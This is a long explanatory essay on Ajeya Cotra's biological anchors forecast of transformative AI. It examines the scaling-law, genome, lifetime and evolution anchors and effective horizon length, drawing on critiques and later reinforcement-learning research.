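In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow in proportion to parameters, an exponent of 1. Jacob Hilton worked out the effect on Cotra's forecast in a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). If a transformative model has to be 100,000 times larger than current ones, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 means training it takes ten times as much compute. He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone who relied on the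 neural network anchors.

The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives a similar answer. If each token counts as one example, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ examples, about nine times as many as under Cotra's law. This would raise all three neural network medians by about one order of magnitude.

It is odd that this discovery delays the forecast, because Hoffmann and colleagues had shown how to get a better model from the same compute. A reply to Hilton in the same discussion attributed the problem to the anchors setting the number of parameters by comparison with a brain, which ignores improvements in smaller models. If a smaller model trained on more data can do the same work, the natural correction is to lower the estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

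A comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) adds a biological reason for doing so. An animal can double its data only by living about twice as long, which is a major disadvantage. Evolution may therefore have favoured brains that are large for the amount of data they learn from. If so, an AI developer with plentiful data could manage with a smaller model. How far the two effects cancel out depends on how much smaller that model could be, which can't be determined from scaling laws for loss.

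The change also mattered less than the central exponent suggests. The reply to Hilton noted that Cotra had used a broad distribution for the exponent, with substantial probability on values of 1 and above.

### The genome as a parameter count

The human genome contains far less information than a list of the brain's synapses would. It has about three billion base pairs, each one of four possible letters. Four letters fit into one byte, so the genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, or 750 megabytes. Evolution searched among these short sets of instructions for growing a brain, without adjusting each connection separately. In the genome anchor, Cotra supposed that AI researchers could do something similar.

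For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the model's compute at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but gave it only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, 400,000 times fewer than in the neural network anchors. She used the same scaling law to estimate how much data it would need. Because evolution gets feedback about once a generation, she set the horizon between 1 and 32 years, with a middle value of about five. The median training requirement was 3 × 10³³ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than for the long-horizon network.

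Cotra doubted that anyone could build such a model soon. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations a second, compared with at most about a thousand in an ordinary network. Researchers would have to understand how a genome directs brain growth, or invent something equally effective. The usual training method also might not work on such a compact description.

She found another reading of the anchor more convincing. A model might have an ordinary number of parameters and learn most things from short examples, but need long examples for a small core of abilities that evolution took generations to refine, such as learning new skills quickly. The size of the genome would then indicate roughly how many of those long examples the model needs.

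But Cotra thought that either version should already have produced better results. She considered a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain that learns to play unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does, with each training example taking one hour of play. Trained as an ordinary network with three billion parameters, it would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. But a mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, and if training needed only one example for each byte of it, the cost would be less than $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to train models that learn new games within minutes. Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor and gave it a weight of 10 per cent.

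### Setting the weights

Cotra chose the weights by judgement, starting with the highest compute estimates. She put the chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough at 90 per cent, and said that 75 per cent would also be defensible but 50 per cent would not.

She then gave an 80 per cent probability that training would need no more compute than the long-horizon network. She started from this anchor because it makes few optimistic assumptions. The model is ten times larger than a brain, has an ordinary design, and must practise learning new skills over months or years, with no shortcuts. It would fall short only if the training method couldn't find a good model at that scale or the numbers were far too low, and she saw no strong reason to be confident of either. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than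 bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. This is a weak check because there is no agreed way to compare a language model's abilities with a bee's.

The medium horizon got the largest weight because she expected researchers to find some shortcuts. For example, a person can reward a model straight away for steps that are likely to help later, so training need not wait for the final result. She gave the short horizon 20 per cent, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. The remaining 15 of the 80 percentage points went to the long horizon.

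The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have 35 per cent of the weight. Those that require more also have 35 per cent, if the 10 per cent for "none of these" is included. The median of the combined distribution is therefore near the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, almost a billion times the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

### How much weight does the lifetime anchor deserve?

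Cotra put only 5 per cent of her probability on the lifetime anchor, although it is the most direct comparison between training an AI and raising a child. She saw two ways it could be right. First, a model much smaller than a brain, running at 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, might be enough, and might learn from examples one to ten seconds long. AI researchers would then have found a far more efficient design than natural selection did. Second, a brain-sized model might learn from far less data than existing models needed, but she knew of no plausible way to achieve that within two to five years.

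Economic evidence also counted against this anchor, which implied a good chance that a company could have trained a transformative model in 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies had that much money and had not done so. World economic growth would also have had to jump from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent without passing through the rates in between.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, disputed most of this in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He argued from assumptions that he said he did not fully believe. He assumed that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from present neural networks. He also assumed that people could understand this algorithm, that nobody has worked it out yet, and that somebody eventually will.

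If so, the enormous amount of data that GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed is irrelevant, because an algorithm that works like the brain's should learn from about as much experience as a brain does. What companies do isn't evidence either, since they can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Byrnes also thought that Cotra's factor of 1,000 counted the inefficiency of machines a second time. By his rough figures, a computer performing Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 200 kilowatts, against the brain's 20 watts, so the conversion from neurons to FLOP already makes the machine 10,000 times less efficient than the brain. Another factor of 1,000 for the general inferiority of human inventions would raise the computer's power use to 200 megawatts.

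He expected the correct factor to be well below 1, at least after a few years of improvements. Carlsmith had estimated the compute needed to reproduce what the brain's neurons do, but a programmer who understood the algorithm could run it directly. A laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer if it simulated every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, some groups of neurons only produce a regular rhythm, and a program could replace a group of 30 such neurons with one line that calculates a sine wave.

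Byrnes concluded that, on his assumptions, training had a better than one in four chance of costing less than $10 million. He gave similar odds that developers would have large, well-tested systems within ten years of understanding the algorithm. He reasoned that neural networks had taken about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made them popular in 2012, to GPT-2 in 2019, and that much of the equipment and expertise would carry over. A simulated childhood could also take less than 30 years. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so at the same rate a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, provided the new algorithm could be divided among as many chips.

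Byrnes's strongest point is about the double counting. Carlsmith's estimate already includes a conversion to computer operations, so Christiano's comparison with other inventions gives little reason for a further penalty. But Cotra also used the data requirements of existing models, which are good evidence about any system built from the algorithms of 2020, and her question was about such systems. Byrnes assumes an algorithm that is not one of these. His scenario is therefore a better argument that the requirement could fall by many orders of magnitude within a few years of a discovery than that it was lower in 2020. Cotra had the requirement halving every two or three years. Byrnes gave no estimate of when such a discovery might come.

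## Does evolution set an upper limit on the computation needed?

Cotra gave only a tenth of her probability to the evolution anchor, the 10⁴¹ FLOP that animal brains have performed since the first neurons. But this figure can also be used to argue for an upper limit on the training requirement. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can use as much computation should do at least as well.

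### Adding up the animals

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animals perform at any one moment. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dated the first ones to the point where animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. (A few lines later she writes a billion years. Both are roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.)

She based her estimate of the amount of computation on nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10²⁰ and 10²² are alive at a time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed each worm performs 10,000 FLOP/s.

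**10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP**

Small animals dominate this sum because there are so many of them. A human brain does about 10¹¹ times as much computation as a nematode's, but there are more than 10¹¹ nematodes for every person. Today's seven billion people together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵. For nearly all of the 600 million years there were few or no people, while the number of worm-sized animals probably stayed about the same, so these animals account for far more of the total computation than people do.

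Cotra had not investigated these figures thoroughly, and counting different animals gives a different total. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating them for a billion years with a very simple model, at about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, would take 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's total. The neuron count was deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. But the most detailed neuron models they considered take about ten million times more computation than the simple one, and would raise the total to around 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

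### From a total to a ceiling

Shulman and Bostrom set out the argument that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process. The next step is that engineers will be able to run an equally powerful process on computers and will therefore get comparable results. A forecaster who only wants an upper limit on training compute doesn't need to assume that engineers will have such computers soon. With enough computation, engineers could copy a method that has worked before or use a better one.

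There are good reasons to expect that a search for intelligence could be more efficient than evolution. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them, and much of the selection that did occur came from contests such as that between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need, and that an animal's survival is a noisy test of its abilities. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could not tell which.

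At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B equals about four seconds of evolution. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt found it hard to take the anchor seriously because it implies that today's systems should be about as capable as a nematode. Their objection is strong evidence against AI needing anything near 10⁴¹ FLOP, but it doesn't weaken the claim that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough.

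### The cost of an environment

That claim has a gap, because Cotra's total counts the computation done by neurons but not the computation needed to simulate the environment they responded to. The forecaster Nuño Sempere points this out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), arguing that nobody can compute how a neuron behaves without also computing the stimuli that reach it. For example, a program that learns Go by playing needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player.

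How much computation simulating the world adds depends on how detailed the simulation has to be. Sempere's examples range from the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, to a £1.2 billion supercomputer built just to simulate the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and an older atmospheric simulation about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

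But those figures are for one machine running one environment, which 10²¹ animals could hardly share. If each animal needed its own game of Minecraft, the environments would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the brains. Allocating computation by area instead would take much less. Another 10²⁵ FLOP/s would only double Cotra's total, and spread over the Earth's surface it would provide 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for every square of ten metres by ten, four times what Minecraft takes. So the objection matters a great deal if a worm's surroundings must be realistic at the scale of a worm, and very little otherwise.

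Other animals are part of the environment too. In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, Winfield argues that estimating how much energy natural evolution used is useful because it forces people to consider co-evolution, in which species adapt to one another. Cotra's total includes the brains of predators, prey and rivals, but not their bodies.

Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably be a more efficient place to evolve intelligence than a close copy of nature. They may well be right, but this reply weakens the argument for a ceiling. Evolution is known to have produced intelligence in the real world, where the physics did not have to be computed, but nobody knows whether it would do so in a simpler world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the least detailed world that would be sufficient.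 They stopped partly because the answer would depend on their guesses about what could produce intelligence, and the anchor was meant to rely on a process known to have produced it.

### A planet where intelligence evolved

Another objection is that Earth may have been lucky. Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or one in a trillion, anyone who looks back at their own planet's history will find that it evolved there, because nobody is around to look back on the planets where it didn't.

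We therefore can't conclude that 10⁴¹ FLOP is usually enough just because Earth's animals performed that much computation and humans evolved. If the odds of humans evolving were one in a trillion, a faithful rerun would almost certainly fail, and engineers would need about a trillion reruns, or 10⁵³ FLOP, for a reasonable chance of success. Shulman and Bostrom consider odds as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make the upper limit useless.

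Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, existing is evidence for theories on which there are many observers. There would be many more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily, so under this assumption our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the assumption should bet on easy evolution even if the other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it, which many people would find hard to accept. Under the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. All such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence either way.

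Anyone who prefers the Self-Sampling Assumption has to look for facts that the selection effect does not guarantee. The effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of those steps happened again elsewhere, as some did. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Its descendants evolved complex learning, memory and tool use several times, in octopuses, crows and elephants as well as apes. One crow, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

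This is good evidence that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's did not take extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the steps before and after. Nervous systems evolved only once in the ancestry these animals share, so that step could have taken extraordinary luck. A crow's brain might also work in a way that would not scale up to a human one. No other animal has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following.

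Timing provides some evidence about the later steps. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from Robin Hanson. People have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes 100 hours takes about as long on average as one that normally takes ten, since both had to be opened within the hour. The time left at the end also averages about the same as the time spent on each hard lock.

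Earth will probably be habitable for about five and a half billion years in total, of which about one billion remain. If the evolution of intelligent life required several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in that time, those steps should be roughly a billion years apart, so there can only have been a few. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of planets with intelligent life would have developed it as early as Earth did. On the same model, at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

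In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil goes further and argues that the change from ape to human happened much too fast to have been a hard step. If what AI still lacks evolved in those last few million years, Earth's luck hardly affects the estimate. Erdil remained unsure of this.

John Schulman replied that even a very lucky planet saves less computation than the odds suggest, because running a search a trillion separate times and keeping the best result is much less useful than running one search for a trillion times as long. Erdil agreed but said that in an infinite universe the number of planets has no limit, so even a modest benefit from each extra planet could add up to any amount. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil later combined Schulman's point with Hanson's model and concluded that the adjustment was probably no more than six orders of magnitude.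 An adjustment of six orders would raise the ceiling to 10⁴⁷ FLOP and delay the date by 12 years, at a growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year. The six-order limit depends heavily on Hanson's model being right.

### What selection worked on

Cotra's total also assumes that the relevant computation took place in neurons. But selection changes genes and acts on whole animals, whose cells deal with many problems without neurons, such as fighting infections. Cotra accepted that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

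*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by "meanderingmoose", proposed simulating evolution down to the molecules. It assumed ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover everything else on Earth, and allowed one operation per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one operation a second was far too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. Even so, the calculation shows how quickly the upper limit rises when the simulation has to include everything.

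Counting neurons can also make the total too high. An engineer running an artificial evolution has to find out which creatures are more capable. Shulman and Bostrom thought testing them could take far fewer operations than simulating each creature's brain for its whole life.

An operation in a worm also differs in value from an operation in a training run, because every training example corrects each parameter in use, while a worm's lifetime of neural activity affects the next generation's genes only through how many offspring the worm leaves. Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, suggested measuring the number of possible brain designs instead and asking how much computation it would take to search them. But she thought nobody yet knew how to specify that set of designs.

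### Limits from energy

The limit can also be estimated from energy, without counting neurons, because every computation on Earth drew on a limited supply. Erdil started from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to temperature. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, enough for some 10⁴⁷ erasures at 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of outer space.

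He then reduced this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than space, each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, and most sunlight plays no part in evolution. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The physics in this estimate is solid, but most of the reductions are guesses, so 10⁴⁵ is not a physical limit.

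Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the bound during a two-month mentorship programme in 2023, and later published the result as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked. They assumed that a joule used by a person produces more computation than the average joule of sunlight. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, converts the Earth's energy into FLOP using the efficiency of either a human body, based on its food intake, or a human brain alone. This gives upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP respectively. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate and at least about a million times lower than Ahuja and Schmidt's own Landauer bound of 6 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP.

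These bounds appear to contain an arithmetical error. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The Earth absorbs 4 × 10³³ joules of sunlight in a billion years, enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP at that efficiency, which is about three million times their figure. The error probably comes from not converting years to seconds. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and multiplying that by a billion reproduces their Landauer bound almost exactly. Erdil's figures agree with the corrected version, since 10⁴⁷ erasures a year at 3 kelvin is equivalent to 10⁴⁵ a year at the temperature of the Earth's surface, or 10⁵⁴ in a billion years.

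| Conversion from energy to FLOP | Published upper bound (FLOP) | With years converted to seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Human body (food energy) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Landauer limit | 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10⁵⁴ |

The correction leaves the ratios between the three bounds unchanged but puts all of them well above 10⁴¹, so they are consistent with Cotra's total but do not lower it. The bounds also apply only to what happened on Earth. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so an energy bound does not answer Sempere's objection about the environment.

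### A ceiling without a central estimate

Using 10⁴¹ FLOP as a ceiling therefore assumes that an adequate environment takes little more computation to simulate than the brains in it, that evolution needed no great luck once nervous systems existed, and that simulating neurons captures what mattered. All three assumptions are plausible, and Erdil's allowance of six orders of magnitude would be enough even if any of them were moderately wrong. The ceiling is loose but still of some use against the view that no amount of computation would be enough. Karnofsky later defended Cotra's whole report as a set of bounds.

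Cotra, though, made 10⁴¹ FLOP the median of her evolution anchor, so half of that anchor's probability lies above the supposed limit. She thought engineers could improve on natural selection and considered lowering the median. She kept it partly to save time and partly to make up for computation she had omitted, such as that of the precursors of neurons. A lower median would also have fallen below the long-horizon network's 10³⁸, which seemed odd to her for an anchor based on a less efficient training method. None of these is a reason to think the requirement is likely to be near 10⁴¹. Applying the reductions that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible gives 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a single H100 can do the last of these in about ten seconds.

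## Why would AI that does longer tasks need more training computation?

A model can learn from a training example only once it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts text gets feedback at every word. A model that plays StarCraft II may have to finish a ten-minute game first, and one that spends an hour on a hard maths problem gets none until somebody checks the answer. Cotra used these cases to explain to Filan what she counted as one example. The model has to run for the whole of each example, so an hour-long example takes 3,600 times as much compute as a one-second example.

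Effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. It grows with the length of the task, and Cotra writes in a report quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* that it also grows when feedback is noisy or misleading, when luck affects the results, or when rare situations matter a great deal.

The table applies her figures for a brain-sized model, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, to examples of different lengths.

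| One example | Length (subjective seconds) | Compute for one example (FLOP) | Compute for all examples (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a few words | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 6.5 × 10³⁰ |
| A ten-minute game | 600 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10³³ |
| An hour on a maths problem | 3,600 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| A year on one project | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| Growing up and having children | 10⁹ | 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10³⁹ |

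Going from the bottom to the top of Cotra's range of task lengths, 1 to 10⁹ seconds, therefore raises the training requirement by nine orders of magnitude. That delays the forecast date by 18 years if the computation available for training grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

Cotra distinguished delayed feedback from ordinary noise. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its answers needs more pictures, but a computer can process them all at once. A model making a pot of coffee, however, has to take several steps in order before anyone can judge the result. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that they would be as short. Game-playing models took account of roughly the next seven seconds in 2015, and the next five to ten minutes by 2020.

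### The case for long examples

It can take years to learn whether a company, research programme or management decision was a good idea. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that an AI can't practise such things a billion times a day in a data centre. Even playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours.

In Cotra's main argument, a model that could take over a large part of the economy would have to learn unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as a person does. Standard training methods are far less efficient, and they had not improved dramatically after decades of use. She therefore expected developers to use ordinary training to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. To find out which of two similar models is better at learning a profession, a developer has to let both spend some time learning one. Evolution was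 under the same constraint, with feedback about once a generation, so Cotra's natural starting assumption was that each round of feedback would require months or years of experience.

She imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. She also imagined a model that spends years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel and gets a grade at the end. A fast computer might fit those years into a few hours, but people could not keep up, so human feedback could make up only a tiny part of training.

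### Ways to avoid them

Cotra also gave several reasons why the examples might not have to be long. Developers can reward promising steps straight away or train a model to imitate experts. Judging a step may also be easier to learn than taking it. If so, a small amount of human feedback could train an automatic judge, which could then grade many more attempts.

Long tasks can also be divided into short steps. Someone who decides to sell a company can usually explain the decision as a series of such steps, such as estimating what the company is worth and comparing that with the offer. A model could learn the short steps, combine many of them to reach a decision, and then learn to produce the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* applies this to whole careers, arguing that if the average employee of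 an AI company stays for less than a year, a chain of short-term employees can evidently do valuable work.

Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones without extra training. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any it has seen. What remains to be learned from long examples may be simple. Cotra gives the example of a simulated body that gets a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Walking is complicated, but the body can learn it from quick feedback. The part it must learn from long examples is to keep going left, which takes very little learning. If training needs one 10,000-step example for every 10,000 one-step examples, the average example is about two steps long.

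So the effective horizon depends on how quickly the number of examples needed falls as the examples get longer. Cotra tried a simple model with ten lengths, each ten times the one before, from one second to 10⁹ seconds. A fraction q of the examples has the shortest length, the same fraction of the remainder has the next length, and so on, until all the examples left have the longest. The average length is 4.4 years if q is 0.2, 15 minutes if q is 0.8, and nine seconds if q is 0.9. Even when q is 0.8, more than half of the compute goes to the one example in two million that lasts 32 years. Nobody knew the value of q, or whether the need for examples falls in this regular way.

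In a comment on Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Daniel Kokotajlo attributed much of his disagreement with Cotra to this question. He thought developers could train mostly on shorter tasks and add a little training on longer ones, and he estimated the requirement at about 10²⁹ FLOP. He took Cotra's estimate to be about 10³⁶ FLOP, somewhat above her actual median.

### What a delayed reward costs

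Cotra told Filan in 2021 that nobody had studied effective horizon length directly. Hilton, Tang and Schulman did so in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), using a deliberately simple task. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Their model labelled handwritten digits and got its reward immediately, but they made the training method spread the credit for each reward over earlier guesses too, as if any of them might have earned it. They varied this artificial horizon, h, from 1 to 256 guesses.

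Their theory divides the noise in each training update into a part that belongs to the task and a part caused by crediting the wrong guesses. The latter is zero when h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h. More noise has to be averaged out over more data, which gives:

**guesses needed ≈ a + b × h**

The constants a and b depend on the model and on how well it has to perform. The number of guesses needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy followed this line closely, though less closely for short horizons and large models. Once h is large, doubling it doubles the training needed, as in Cotra's formula. For small h, the constant a accounts for most of the training, so a longer horizon adds little.

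Hilton and colleagues also found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training to play the video game Dota 2 efficiently as to label digits, and thought a longer horizon might explain the gap. But each digit in their experiment was independent of the last, so the model never had to complete one step before attempting the next. On real tasks, this dependence between steps is often the main difficulty. If a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it will complete 50 steps in a row about once in 70,000 attempts. If training relies on such rare successes, the computation needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, much faster than Cotra assumed.

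Companies now train models on next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning, which often gives a reward only at the end of an attempt. In his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared how much a model can learn from each stage, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

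| Kind of training | Tokens per piece of feedback | Most the model can learn per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, early | 1 | 16 |
| Next-token prediction, for most of training | 1 | about 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard maths problems | more than 10,000 | less than 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on software tasks that take people about 1.5 hours | about 1,000,000 | less than 0.000001 |

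The last row relies on Ord's guess at how many tokens OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote on such tasks. One bit per attempt is the maximum, reached when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits, because an expected failure provides little information.

These figures are upper limits on how much a model can learn, and Ord warned against reading too much into them. A developer can score partial success, and knowing whether an attempt worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that a reward carries little information, but all of it concerns the task, and the features of an attempt that don't affect the reward average out over many attempts. A model that learns from demonstrations has to absorb a lot of detail without being told which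 parts matter. So a millionfold difference in bits need not mean a millionfold difference in the compute needed to learn something useful.

Ord's later *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models and found that matching the improvement from letting a model use 100 times more compute on each answer takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. In *How well does RL scale?*, the version he posted on a forum, he estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times more next-token prediction. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Because the million-fold estimate depends on a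 chain of rough conversions, it is better evidence that delayed feedback increases the compute needed for training than of the size of that increase.

### From short tasks to long ones

Developers can avoid much of this extra training computation if models learn from short tasks first. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* by chaining primary-school maths problems so that each answer appears in the next problem. A small, three-billion-parameter model solved 83 per cent of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 69 per cent of two-problem chains and 57 per cent of three-problem chains. It solved only 35 and 20 per cent, so keeping track of intermediate results seems to be a separate skill.

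The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the final answer. A curriculum that started with single problems and lengthened the chains one problem at a time raised accuracy from 7 to 19 per cent on chains of four, and from 4 to 10 per cent on chains of five. Training on single problems alone hardly helped with chains. Training on a random mixture of lengths didn't help, and nor did training only on chains of five, because the model so rarely got one right.

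Some of this improvement was on lengths the model had not yet practised. After training on chains of up to three, it solved 16 per cent of chains of four, which gave it enough successes to learn from at the next stage. Motwani and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of the problem, that such a curriculum makes the number of attempts needed grow polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the length of the chain, which is about as good as training with feedback on every step.

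Training on short tasks does not always transfer to longer ones, though. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to complete four-step workflows perfectly but completed only 5 of 20 workflows with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. A larger model that trained on sixteen-step examples completed all 20. This model learned from demonstrations and the chained-maths model learned from rewards, so the results are not directly comparable, but in both cases the models needed some practice at the longer lengths.

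Ord suspected that reinforcement learning produces narrow skills, since DeepMind's early game-playing systems got worse at one game when they learned another. There is some evidence against this for models that have already learned from text. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on just 363 long tasks that involved using several software tools. The model improved by 3 to 10 percentage points on five outside tests, including two of software engineering, which was not among the training tasks.

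Developers are also finding ways to shorten the wait for feedback. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that first learned from long records of work cut into pieces, then practised under progressively longer time limits. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) shows a model other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. The model then becomes much better at predicting how a half-finished attempt will turn out, and its predictions can serve as intermediate feedback.

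These results favour Kokotajlo's view over an effective horizon of a year or more. Models that learned mostly from single tokens went on to do tasks lasting hours after further training on attempts much shorter than a year. But chains of five sums and workflows of sixteen steps are far simpler than running a company, and none of these experiments measured how the number of long examples needed falls as tasks get longer, which determines the average. Cotra told Filan she would put far more weight on short horizons if a model learned a certain kind of puzzle game with much less compute than hour-long examples imply. The game would take good players an hour and give no reward until they solved it.

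### Three different horizons

Ngo, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, used task length differently, to rank AI systems by ability. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia questions. A one-hour AGI sits exams and diagnoses patients, a one-day AGI develops new apps, and a one-month AGI founds start-ups and makes scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because nearly all longer projects can be split into shorter tasks.

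In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He based this partly on Cotra's argument that training AI to do longer tasks takes more compute. He added that longer tasks also take more real time, so developers collect less data, and that the longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations it was trained on. He predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would build and distribute whole apps by itself and beat anyone at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes. He expected that the best humans would still be better at carrying out a plan over several days.

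A commenter objected that what a person does during a task matters more than how long it takes. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a month, but is mostly reading. Someone who spends a month designing a new kind of laser sensor builds up ideas that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think.

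METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures something closer to Ngo's t than to Cotra's horizon.

| | What the time describes | Whose time | How forecasters get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's effective horizon length | Experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped | The model's, in training | They assume it |
| Ngo's t | Time allowed to the experts whom the AI beats at most tasks | People's | They judge it |
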